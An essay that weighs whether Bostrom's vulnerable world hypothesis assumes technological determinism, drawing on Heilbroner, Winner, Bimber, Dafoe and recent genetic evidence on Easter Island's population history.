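# Is the Vulnerable World Hypothesis Technological Determinism? The Objections and the Replies

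## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the charge of technological determinism

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, the claim that at some level of technology civilization will almost certainly be devastated, unless the world first acquires far stronger policing or international government than it has now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, named and defined the hypothesis in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), an article in the journal *Global Policy*.

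In 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society can go on existing, "or must such a society inevitably bring itself to destruction". *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an encyclopedia entry on the online forum LessWrong, lists that speech as an early version of the hypothesis. More recently, *ASI existential risk*, by the writer and physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), treats the hypothesis as the best way to understand the danger from artificial superintelligence. Nielsen thinks this danger comes mainly from the technological power such systems would confer, and less from the chance of their going rogue.

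Critics of Bostrom and his field call this way of thinking technological determinism. They argue that it treats technology as something that happens to societies rather than something societies make.

### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Others have been shades of gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mix of good and bad. He considers the total effect on people overwhelmingly good, and cites a population about a thousand times larger than ten thousand years ago and, over the last two centuries, higher incomes and longer lives.

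A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn one yet. Bostrom gives humanity no credit for this: in his opinion it reflects luck, and no special care or wisdom in technology policy. The draw is also one-way. People can invent things but cannot un-invent them, so a black ball, once out of the urn, stays out. (Later in the article he adjusts the picture to allow for clues about a ball's colour before anyone draws it.)

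Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs, ideologies and memes as well as machines, so in principle a black ball could be a way of organizing people.

### What the hypothesis states

In the urn metaphor, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom then states more carefully that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities with which civilization is extremely likely to be devastated, unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Most of the dispute is about the wording of this second version.

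The careful version claims more than the urn version, because a black ball could be in the urn without anyone ever drawing it, and someone might draw it without disaster following. The existence claim is that at least one black ball is among the possible technologies. The attainment claim is that people will eventually reach it if technological development continues. The devastation claim is that once they reach it in the semi-anarchic default condition, devastation is extremely likely. None of these claims includes a date, and "at some point" could mean ten years or a thousand.

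Bostrom describes the present world order as a "semi-anarchic default condition" with three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable mechanism for solving coordination problems among states, especially where vital security interests are at stake. Third, actors have diverse motives. Many people and states pursue money, power, status or convenience, and a few actors belong to what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", those who would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them too.

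Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers conditions within states. Even well-run states fail to prevent every murder, and he treats that failure as a degree of anarchy. A society can survive it when one murderer can kill only a few people, but perhaps not when one can kill millions.

Bostrom counts as devastation any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP lasting over a decade. Today, 15 per cent of the population is about 1.2 billion people. By his reckoning, that is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined, while the Great Depression cut world output by 15 per cent or less. Bostrom mentions a stronger variant of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, but sets it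 aside because he is interested in what could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic changes in policing and government, and he thinks something well short of human extinction could do so.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration is an altered history of nuclear weapons. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he conceived the nuclear chain reaction, the principle behind both the reactor and the bomb. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

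In this version Szilard sees at once that he must keep his discovery secret, but he cannot. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Silence would only delay the problem, because physics keeps advancing, and an insight that took a genius in 1933 will soon be within reach of any inventive science student.

The hypothetical Szilard goes to the government with Einstein's help, as the real one did. The real American government responded by building the bomb. In the altered history, it might try to ban nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories, and it would have to defend the ban against legal and political challenge without disclosing the reason for it. Suppose it succeeds. Universities close their physics departments, leaving many researchers and doctoral students wondering what the secret is. Some work it out. Of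 those, some tell a colleague to show that they know, and perhaps one publishes in the belief that the ban is wrong. Employees of the guarded laboratories let information slip, and spies carry it abroad. Foreign physicists, whom the ban never covered, discover the method for themselves.

The remaining option is to control the ingredients, but a civilization can hardly give up metal. A government could outlaw glass and confiscate windowpanes, but broken pieces would lie around for a long time. It could seize batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. Bostrom supposes that the political will for such measures would probably arrive after bombs had gone off in a few cities. In his optimistic ending, people have abandoned the cities and live without electricity or glass, under a regime of informers, police raids and on-the-spot execution for possessing forbidden materials. In his pessimistic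 ending, order collapses into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons, which end only when nobody can build another bomb. Even then the knowledge survives, and the danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make sheet glass and generate electricity.

The key step in the argument concerns human motives more than physics. Any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity, or for extortion. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million has such a motive and that no threat of punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion, that is over eight thousand people. They need not coordinate or even know of one another; the argument requires only that several hundred of them each destroy one city.

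The more destruction a technology can cause in a single incident, the harder it can be to use and still make civilization vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities might well escape, and Bostrom doubts that civilization would count as vulnerable. It would if the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

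### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes illustrates one of four types of vulnerability. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and people accidentally devastate civilization by going ahead with it, believing that its benefits outweigh its harms. An example would be a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into strange matter. In a Type-1 vulnerability, such as easy nukes, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, have the means to devastate civilization and an incentive to use them, as two nuclear powers would if either could escape retaliation by striking first and destroying the other's arsenal. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up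 to devastation, as it would if global warming were several times worse.

Only Type-1 requires people who actively want destruction. Bad luck is enough for Type-0, and in both Type-2 cases actors with ordinary motives do the harm.

### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but says it would seem to him "unreasonable, given the available evidence, to be at all confident" that it is false. He thinks the case for stronger surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, so even a reader who merely cannot rule it out has some reason to favour them.

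Bostrom also says that the hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed. Under the hypothesis, devastation becomes extremely likely if technological development continues and the semi-anarchic default condition persists. A forecast of disaster therefore needs a further premise, the persistence assumption, which is that the default condition will still hold when the black ball arrives. Bostrom does not assert this premise, and he lists four ways the world might escape: restricting technological development, changing the distribution of human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. He expects only limited help from the first two. He thinks policing and global governance together would protect against most vulnerabilities, but he declines to judge whether they would be desirable all things considered, and he acknowledges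 that they could entrench despotic regimes.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp do not take these disclaimers at face value. In the 2021 preprint of *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how scholars study human extinction, they read Bostrom's article as an argument for "extreme, ubiquitous surveillance". They point out that he chose to publish it in a policy journal and then presented the idea in a TED talk, on a popular podcast and in a magazine, and they infer that he did not intend "an innocuous thought experiment". They may well be right about his intentions, but someone could accept that and still think the hypothesis true.

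### Technological determinism and social shaping

Technological determinism is a family of views that technology develops by its own logic, drives social change, or both. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines the strong form as the combination of both claims. A person could hold either claim without the other, since the first is about where technologies come from and the second is about what they do.

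The standard example of the idea that technology drives social change is Karl Marx's remark, quoted by Chandler (1995), that the windmill gives you "society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you "society with the industrial capitalist". Taken literally, this means that the social order follows from the machine. Marx may not have meant it literally, and Chandler notes that several of his defenders deny that he was a determinist.

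In softer versions of technological determinism, circumstances moderate a technology's effects, but the technology keeps some causal power of its own. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) describes determinism as a position that social science has largely rejected. So when scholars who study technology and society call someone's reasoning determinist, they are usually objecting to it.

The rival view, social shaping, holds that social groups, institutions and interests influence which technologies people make, what form those technologies take and what they do. In *The Social Construction of Technology*, Klein and Kleinman state the central idea that technical considerations leave room for more than one design, so whichever design emerges, "it could have been different".

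The bicycle is a standard example. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used it to develop the approach in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), and Rosen summarises the case in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*. The "safety bicycle" took nineteen years to settle into its familiar form, with low wheels, a chain drive to the rear wheel, a diamond frame and air tyres. Pinch and Bijker focus on riders and would-be riders, rather than treating the earlier high-wheeled machine as a crude first attempt that engineers were bound to improve in this way. The crucial groups were women, elderly men and racing cyclists. Women and elderly men saw the high-wheeler as unsafe, and low wheels and air tyres addressed that complaint. On this account, the new design was an improvement only relative to a particular group's problem, and the bicycle might have settled into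 another shape if other groups had counted for more.

The urn metaphor fits poorly with the bicycle example, because the balls in an urn have their colours before anyone draws them, and drawing a ball doesn't change its colour.

### The objections and the reply

Bostrom faces several charges of technological determinism. The most general is that he treats technology as a force that advances by its own momentum, whatever societies decide. In the published chapter *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make this charge against the dominant approach to existential risk as a whole, in which, they argue, hazards seem to arise from "inevitable and near-autonomous technological progress". The work of Bostrom's they cite there is an earlier idea, the technological completion conjecture, according to which humanity will in the long run obtain all important basic capabilities if development does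 not cease.

Another objection is that Bostrom lets technology change while holding governance and human motives fixed. The astronomer Milan Ćirković makes a similar argument in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He denies that the apocalyptic residual is constant, arguing that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant fraction of its members.

Another objection is that the hypothesis has no historical precedent, since no human civilization appears to have destroyed itself with its own inventions. Bostrom concedes the fact and attributes it to luck.

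Defenders of the hypothesis can answer the charge of determinism with Bostrom's restatement of it in the passage on how the world might escape. He restates it as a conditional claim about what some possible technology would do if development continued and the default condition persisted. The claim does not include a prediction that development will continue or that the condition will persist.

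## Which kind of technological determinism the hypothesis assumes

Whether a conditional claim can still be determinist depends on what "determinist" means, and writers on technology have used the word for quite different ideas. The political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted these ideas into normative, unintended-consequence and nomological accounts in an essay for a 1994 collection on the subject, according to *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of the collection on the blog The Frailest Thing.

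### Bimber, Heilbroner and Winner

In a normative account, technology appears to run by itself because people have stopped arguing about what it is for and treat efficiency or technical success as reason enough to go ahead. The political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) quotes an example in *Autonomous Technology*, from J. Robert Oppenheimer's 1954 testimony about the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer recalled that the American programme of 1949 had made little technical sense, so one could still argue against wanting such a weapon at all, but the programme of 1951 was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

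Unintended-consequence accounts start from the observation that a technology can have effects its adopters did not choose. Winner's example is the Skolts, a reindeer-herding people in northern Finland, who took up snowmobiles to make the annual round-up faster and got several other changes they had not chosen. They gave up the winter herding that had kept them close to their animals, and tame reindeer went back to the wild. The herds shrank, perhaps because being chased by snowmobiles strained pregnant females. Many families sold reindeer to pay for the machines, and a highly egalitarian society soon had winners and losers.

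In a nomological, or law-like, account, technology develops according to its own laws and society has to adapt to each stage. Bimber accepts only this as proper determinism. A norm-based account treats human attitudes as the cause, so it is not really about technology. An unintended-consequence account describes outcomes that nobody planned, but the lack of a plan is no evidence that anything fixed them in advance. Using Karl Marx's thought as a test case, Bimber concludes that a nomological theory of history would be implausible and recommends dropping the word "determinism" from the debate. Critics who call Bostrom a determinist usually mean something looser, since by Bimber's standard they would be accusing him of a view that hardly anyone could defend.

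The blog review names the economist Robert Heilbroner as the representative nomological thinker, though his essay is more careful than a reader might expect from that label. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), Heilbroner asks whether technology develops in a fixed sequence and, separately, whether a given technology imposes a particular social order.

Heilbroner thinks there is a fixed sequence, at least for societies that want to develop productive technology. The steam-mill comes after the hand-mill, and nuclear power after electricity, because technical progress follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". His evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently, that technology seldom leaps (nobody experimented with electricity in 1500), and that many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what people will be able to do in twenty-five or even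 fifty years. He thinks two constraints explain these patterns. People must understand a technology before they can build it, and they must also have the means to manufacture it. Hero of Alexandria built a toy steam engine in antiquity, but James Watt and Matthew Boulton, who wanted useful power, had great trouble fitting a piston to its cylinder and could not have succeeded without a metal-working industry. Heilbroner says this is only a plausible case that deserves further research.

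Heilbroner is more hesitant about social order. A technology does require a certain kind of workforce and supervision. A steam-powered factory, for example, needs people who arrive when the machinery starts. But the Soviet Union ran much the same machinery as the capitalist countries, so Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. Machines also reflect the society that designs them, including how well educated its workers are and what they cost. Heilbroner therefore settles for what William James called "soft determinism", in which technology acts powerfully on society but is also shaped by it.

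Heilbroner concludes that technological determinism is a problem of a particular period, in which technical change has been unleashed while the agencies for controlling it are "still rudimentary". He thinks it will remain a problem until the public has far more control over technology than it has ever had. This closely resembles Bostrom's "unless" clause, because both men make technology's power over society depend on the weakness of certain institutions. But Heilbroner means control over technical change itself, while Bostrom means policing and agreements between states.

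Winner uses "autonomous technology" as a label for every view on which technology has somehow escaped human control. He divides strong determinism into two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and that changes in technology are the most important source of social change. He thinks no one can prove either, because no one can isolate a single cause among climate, religion, markets and the rest. But he also thinks scholars who make this point dismiss the subject too quickly. He prefers to describe the modern condition as "technological drift", in which many innovations interact and lead societies to outcomes that nobody chose.

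The French social theorist Jacques Ellul has a reputation as the most extreme technological determinist, yet Winner finds an "if... then" argument in his work: if people everywhere want innovations, if organized communities of researchers exist in every technical field, and if there is a stock of existing techniques to recombine, then technology will expand without limit. This claim is as conditional as Bostrom's, but Ellul is a determinist because he also believes that all the conditions hold and that no individual can do anything about them. Bostrom's defenders therefore cannot clear him of determinism just by pointing out that his claim is conditional, because the charge also depends on whether he thinks the condition could fail.

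### Military-economic adaptationism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has given the most developed modern defence of a moderate determinism. He wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject and restated his view in a 2025 podcast interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. When he began his doctorate, in a Cornell University department known for social constructivism, his teachers told him that technological determinism was a critic's term for a position that no serious person held.

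Dafoe instead treats technological determinism as a family of claims, some of them easy to accept. The mildest is "technological politics", the idea that people can pursue political aims through design. Planners built the straight boulevards of Paris partly so that cavalry could reach riots quickly. "Technological momentum" is the inertia of a system that people have already paid for, such as a city laid out for cars. Thomas Hughes, the historian who proposed the idea, thought that social shaping best explains young systems and determinism best explains mature ones. Dafoe also includes unintended consequences and the older view, which he does not share, that technology is an agent in its own right. His main interest is in long-run trends. Energy use, building heights and the speed of travel have all risen over the centuries, and he doubts that the combined aims of individuals can explain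 this.

Dafoe reconciles determinists with constructivists by arguing that they study history at different scales. Scholars who study particular decisions, through interviews and archives, nearly always conclude that people and their ideas made the difference, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns that no one in particular intended. Dafoe thinks both can be right. Suppose one group of scientists explains ripples on water by the wind, and another by stones that people throw in. Then someone who has travelled the world reports that the water is highest when the moon is overhead. The other scientists would be right to ask how the moon pulls on water, but wrong to dismiss the report merely because no one can yet explain it.

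Dafoe's answer to that question is military-economic adaptationism. When a new capability becomes available, every group is at first free to ignore it. Then one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger in war. Its neighbours must either copy it or gradually lose resources, and perhaps territory, to their rival. After enough rounds of this, most surviving societies use the technology, including those that would have preferred to live without it. The technology does nothing by itself at any step. Critics of determinism often say that a technology opens a door but compels nobody to go through it. Dafoe agrees that technology only opens the door, but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

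Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and, according to Dafoe, paid them not to make guns until the skill was lost. In 1853 US Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He promised to return with more ships. After some fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Japan had made a real choice, but it lasted about two hundred years only because stronger powers left the country alone. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less time.

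This case is unusually clear, and Dafoe admits that most are murkier. Societies usually anticipate a threat and adapt early, much as an aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of planes. This plausibly explains how competition could matter even in peacetime, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a government modernizes its industry with no enemy in sight, Dafoe can say that it has internalized the pressure of competition, while a constructivist can say that it believes in capitalism or national greatness. Dafoe concedes this difficulty. He also concedes that military competition has declined, although he thinks an appeal to national security can still move governments. He uses British electricity as an example of slower pressure. Local power stations suited the country's taste for local democracy and survived until about the Second World War, when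 their cost became excessive and Britain moved towards a national grid.

### What each claim needs

The three claims inside the hypothesis, and the persistence assumption that a forecast of disaster would add to them, need different amounts of determinism.

| Claim | Part of the hypothesis? | Determinism it needs | What a critic can dispute without denying the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: at least one black ball is among the possible technologies | Yes | None | Whether any technology is that dangerous in every society like ours |
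| Attainment: continued development will eventually reach it | Yes | A modest claim about origins: sustained research reaches such capabilities in the end, by whatever route | Whether research explores all the possibilities or only those that someone will pay for |
| Devastation: in the default condition, reaching it makes devastation extremely likely | Yes | Soft determinism about effects: technology and social conditions produce the outcome together | Whether enough people would use the technology, and whether others could stop them |
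| Persistence: the default condition will still hold when the black ball arrives | No | None about technology, only a forecast that institutions will not change in time | Whether governments would respond to warnings |

The existence claim is about what is physically possible. If easy nukes had been possible, that would have been true before anyone knew it and regardless of what anyone wanted. But Bostrom defines a black ball by what it does to the civilization that invents it, so the claim that one exists is partly a claim about civilizations. The existence claim is free of determinism only if we read it as a claim about a physical capability and treat what people would do with that capability as part of the devastation claim.

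The attainment claim does assume something about how technology develops. Bostrom writes that if research continues and there is a black ball in the urn, "we will eventually reach it and pull it out". This is weaker than Heilbroner's thesis in one way, since people could reach the black ball by many routes and make discoveries in any order. But it is also stronger, because a fixed sequence of discoveries would not guarantee that people ever found the black ball. A society could go from the hand-mill to the reactor without ever pursuing the line of research that leads to it. Bostrom's earlier completion conjecture would supply that guarantee.

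The history of the bicycle is weaker evidence against the determinism the hypothesis assumes than one might expect. Pinch and Bijker found that the form of a machine was open to social choice, whereas Bostrom's careful version concerns "a set of capabilities". Heilbroner cites a count, by the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, of 21 basically different means of flying. Social groups may well have decided which of these became the airliner, but with so many available, it would have been very hard to prevent human flight altogether. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* points out that innovation takes no straight path from theory to application, but this matters little because an indirect path can still lead to the same capability. The critic has a stronger case with a capability that nobody wants and that only one obscure line of research would uncover.

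Dafoe's mechanism only partly supports the attainment claim. It explains well why states and firms keep funding research, and so why development is likely to continue. But competition favours technologies that give their owners an advantage, and a device that anyone could use to destroy a city gives its owner none. If people discover a black ball of that sort, it will probably be a by-product of research they pursued for other reasons, as in Bostrom's story about Szilard.

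The devastation claim is about technology's effects, and it needs much less than Winner's strong determinism, the view that a society's technical base decides its whole way of life. Bostrom makes the outcome depend on both the technology and the semi-anarchic default condition, which has two institutional features and a third that concerns what people want. This is soft determinism in Heilbroner's sense, and a critic who rejects it has to reject a particular estimate of how people would behave.

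Persistence is the claim critics most often have in mind when they complain that Bostrom treats society as fixed, but strong technological determinism counts against it. If technology remakes the social order, then a technology as momentous as a black ball, or the ones leading up to it, ought to remake policing and government as well. Heilbroner, for example, predicted in 1967 that technical change would push societies towards "a much greater degree of organization and deliberate control". A determinist theory would support persistence only with the added claim that institutions react slowly. The sociologist William Ogburn made that claim in his theory of "cultural lag", which holds that institutions trail technology by some years. Such a lag would be long enough for disaster if the black ball came without warning, but perhaps not if people could see it coming.

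### Three phrases in Bostrom's article

Some sentences in the article sound more determinist than the hypothesis does. One is "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." Taken alone, this means only that inventions are not forgotten, which leaves open whether they were bound to occur. It is also not quite true of single countries, since Dafoe says Tokugawa Japan "sort of uninvented the firearms". But the example still supports Bostrom, because other countries kept their guns and brought them back to Japan by sea. To un-invent something, people would have to forget it everywhere and keep anyone from working it out again. Bostrom does allow that a period of vulnerability could end through technological regress, if people lost the means to make the weapon.

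Bostrom also says that Szilard's idea "is bound to occur to others". Here he does rely on the view that once a field is ready for a discovery, someone will make it, and there is respectable evidence for that view. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber collected cases in which people independently made the same advance at about the same time, among them the telegraph, photography and the periodic law of the elements. If Alexander Graham Bell had not produced the telephone in 1876, Elisha Gray or someone else would have done so within a year or two. Kroeber called this a limited form of determinism, in which a culture at a given stage makes certain inventions very likely. Winner discusses it alongside a conversation among German physicists held prisoner by the Allies in 1945, just after they heard about Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg argued that if Otto Hahn had not discovered uranium fission, Enrico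 Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have found it a few years later.

Heisenberg reconstructed that conversation from memory, and he had a stake in its conclusion that a discoverer bears no special responsibility. Still, he was probably right about fission, since several able groups were working on the same problems. Kroeber's cases are harder to generalize from because they are all discoveries that somebody made, so they can't show how many possible discoveries nobody has made or ever will. The evidence therefore supports Bostrom's sentence about Szilard, who worked in a crowded field, better than it supports the attainment claim for every black ball.

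Bostrom mentions determinism by name only when he discusses differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones. He calls this policy "compatible with plausible forms of technological determinism". Even if people were bound to develop every technology they can, he argues, the timing would still matter. A vaccine is much more valuable if it arrives before the pathogen than after it. Bostrom assumes this determinism only for the sake of argument.

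The word "plausible" matters in that sentence because, if Heilbroner's single avenue were strictly correct, the order of inventions would be fixed and people could change only how fast they arrived. Bostrom needs a looser picture, in which some technologies must precede others but many could come in either order. He gives one by revising his urn metaphor. The urn is probably "highly tubular", he says, because a society with jet planes will not be using flint axes. Elastic bands also join some of the balls, so pulling one out drags others with it. Dafoe's example of the freedom this leaves is that people could have invented the seatbelt before the car. He thinks the policy is important but doubts that it is often feasible. Someone has to identify two technically viable paths, which businesses would pay a great deal to know, and then foresee where each would lead.

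### An uneven fit across the four types

The charge of determinism is weakest against the vulnerabilities that Bostrom explains by incentives. His Type-2a example is a safe first strike. By the mid-1960s, each superpower could expect to have enough weapons left after an attack to retaliate, largely because neither could find all of the other's submarines. Bostrom supposes instead that submarines were easy to track, that one nuclear explosion destroyed other warheads over a much wider radius, and that missile launches were very hard to detect. Whoever struck first would then survive more or less unharmed, or would believe so, and fear alone could start a war.

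In this scenario, technology changes leaders' incentives, but leaders still have to decide to act on them. Bostrom himself says the situation would be much less alarming if the two powers regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. The same missiles would then lead to a different result, as a believer in social shaping would expect. This type of vulnerability also fits Dafoe's mechanism best, since rivalry between states produces the pressure.

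Type-2b is similar but involves more people. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of a year's income, but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt that many. The guess may be too gloomy, but it is about how people respond to prices and temptation, and if that makes it technological determinism, the label would also fit most of economics. A tax or a change in morals could alter the result.

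Type-1 is a harder case. Hero's steam engine remained a toy because ancient society had no use for it, and historians of technology have many other examples of inventions that were not taken up until a society wanted them. Easy nukes would not need such wide demand, because a few hundred willing users would be enough. Social groups would therefore lose one of the main ways they decide what becomes of an invention. Yet Bostrom's argument that the technology would lead to disaster is closer to an insurer's reasoning than to a theory of history. He estimates how many such people there are and says the result almost follows from the law of large numbers.

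Bostrom uses determinist language for Type-0, the hidden accident, which he describes as "technology-fated" devastation. His definition of Type-0 is the only one that doesn't mention the semi-anarchic default condition. For a case to count as Type-0, he also requires that the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had been properly coordinated.

A case that Bostrom excludes from Type-0 shows how strictly he means this. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists miscalculated the power of a different bomb, tested as Castle Bravo. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom combines the two events. He imagines that careful work in the 1940s had left a 1 per cent chance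 of igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. A resulting catastrophe would have been an accident in the sense that nobody wanted it, but Bostrom counts it as Type-2a because rivalry had pushed the leaders into taking the risk. He reserves Type-0 for bad luck that coordination would not have prevented.

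So the charge fits Type-0 best, but even there it needs qualifying. The "fated" part is a physical fact that no one has noticed, and Bimber would presumably call the result an unintended consequence, not determinism. People also have some control over how carefully they check before they proceed. Bostrom grants that more caution could help with a Type-0 vulnerability, provided that less cautious people do not rush in afterwards with the same technology.

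### Talk of inevitability

Another objection is that determinist talk does harm, whether or not it is true. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that people now make this criticism of AI companies. Critics say that company leaders' talk of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) as something that is simply coming deprives citizens of the agency to imagine AI differently. Wiblin suggested an older version of the objection, in which people adopt a harmful technology and excuse themselves by saying that competition left them no choice.

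Dafoe replies that giving people "a naive model of what's possible" doesn't help them. Some efforts to change history achieve nothing because they meet an equal pressure in the other direction, while others have lasting effects. Anyone who wants to do good needs to know which are which. On this view, an accurate account of the constraints adds to people's agency because it helps them see where their efforts can make a lasting difference.

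This advice is hard to fault, but it assumes that the constraints are as Dafoe describes them, and his own theory gives the critics an argument. He says that competition acts largely through anticipation, because people adapt to threats that have not yet arrived. If so, people's beliefs about their rivals are part of how competition works. A government whose advisers say the other side will certainly build some weapon has a reason to build it first, which helps to make the prediction true. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that even if technology does not drive history, the belief of influential people that it does "has real consequences". The historian Rosalind Williams, in the collection that The Frailest Thing reviews, goes further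 and asks whose interests the belief serves.

The complaint against Bostrom is strongest where expectations can cause the harm, as in an arms race. It is weak against easy nukes, where the danger would be the same whatever people had said about it beforehand. Bostrom also doesn't tell readers that they can do nothing, though he credits people with much more power over their institutions than over what they invent. He thinks it could make sense to give up particularly perilous lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, but he calls a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising" and "hardly realistic". Yet he treats worldwide surveillance and effective global government, neither of which has ever existed, as things that people might deliberately bring about.

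## The objection that no easy technology has ever ended a civilization

If the urn held no black balls, it would matter far less how much control people have over what they invent. The simplest objection to the claim that it holds some is that nobody has ever seen one. People have tamed fire, smelted metal, mixed gunpowder, synthesized nerve gas and split the atom, and none of this seems to have ended a civilization. Some of these inventions were easy to use as well as dangerous. Anyone can light a fire, and for much of history people lived in towns of wood and thatch, where some of their neighbours had grudges or delusions. Towns burned, sometimes to the ground, and the survivors rebuilt them. If a few malicious people with an easy means of destruction were enough to end a civilization, it should have happened somewhere in the ten thousand years since farming began, when most societies had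 far weaker policing than a modern state. A believer in social shaping can explain why it didn't, because people who live with a danger learn to protect themselves, for example by building in brick and keeping a night watch.

Bostrom agrees that no human civilization appears to have destroyed itself with its own inventions, although inventions have transformed many. His explanation is that "we have just been lucky". But luck can explain the record only if the urn holds black balls, and someone who thinks it holds none doesn't need that explanation.

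### Partial precedents

Bostrom mentions some cases that come close. He says that the inventions that let Europeans cross oceans and project force overseas could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Much earlier, the superior technology of *Homo sapiens* probably helped to drive the Neanderthals and Denisovans to extinction. But a black ball by definition destroys its inventors, and in these cases the inventors prospered while their technology helped to end other societies. The cases fit Dafoe's account of competition better, since the victims suffered because they lacked what their rivals had, and a government that took this as a warning would want to invent faster.

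In a footnote he looks to other species, treating evolutionary adaptations as a kind of invention. For example, a plant population that switches to fertilizing itself may benefit at first and later die out, a victim of its own "invention". But a plant cannot notice that something is going wrong and change course, and critics think this ability is what protects human societies.

The closest human cases are Easter Island (Rapa Nui) and Mesa Verde in the American Southwest. Bostrom cites Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) for the view that the people of both places cut down their forests and then suffered environmental collapse. He writes only that their technological practices "may" have brought about their demise, at least in part.

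Even that now looks too strong for Rapa Nui. In the familiar story, the islanders grew to about 15,000, felled their trees, and fell into famine and war in the 1600s, leaving only 1,500 to 3,000 people when Europeans visited in the next century. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) tested this story with the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains collectors had taken to Paris in the 1870s and 1930s. A population crash leaves traces in the DNA of later generations, because they all descend from a few survivors. The geneticists estimated changes in the size of the breeding population over the last hundred generations, then simulated histories with and without a crash in the 1600s. Histories in which the population fell to half or less did not fit the genomes. The best match was slow growth from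 the first settlement until the 1860s. In that decade Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders, and smallpox then reduced the population to about 110.

Other evidence supports this. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021) fitted four models of the island's population to its radiocarbon dates. There were too few dates to show which model was right, but none of the models included a collapse before Europeans came. Science News' *A new study challenges the idea* reports a peak population of about 3,900, estimated from an analysis of the island's rock gardens. If that is correct, the population never reached 15,000 and could not have collapsed from that number.

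Easter Island did lose its trees. According to Binghamton University's *Rats played major role in Easter Island’s deforestation, study reveals*, the archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo put much of the blame on rats that came with the first settlers. The rats had no predators and ate the nuts of a palm that took some seventy years to bear fruit, while the settlers cleared land for sweet potatoes. Lipo calls the result a sad loss but no disaster for the people, whose food came from the cleared land. The loss may have been more harmful than he suggests, because Moreno-Mayar and colleagues say that a shortage of wood for canoes eventually cut the island off. They also stress that ecological damage cannot be measured from genomes.

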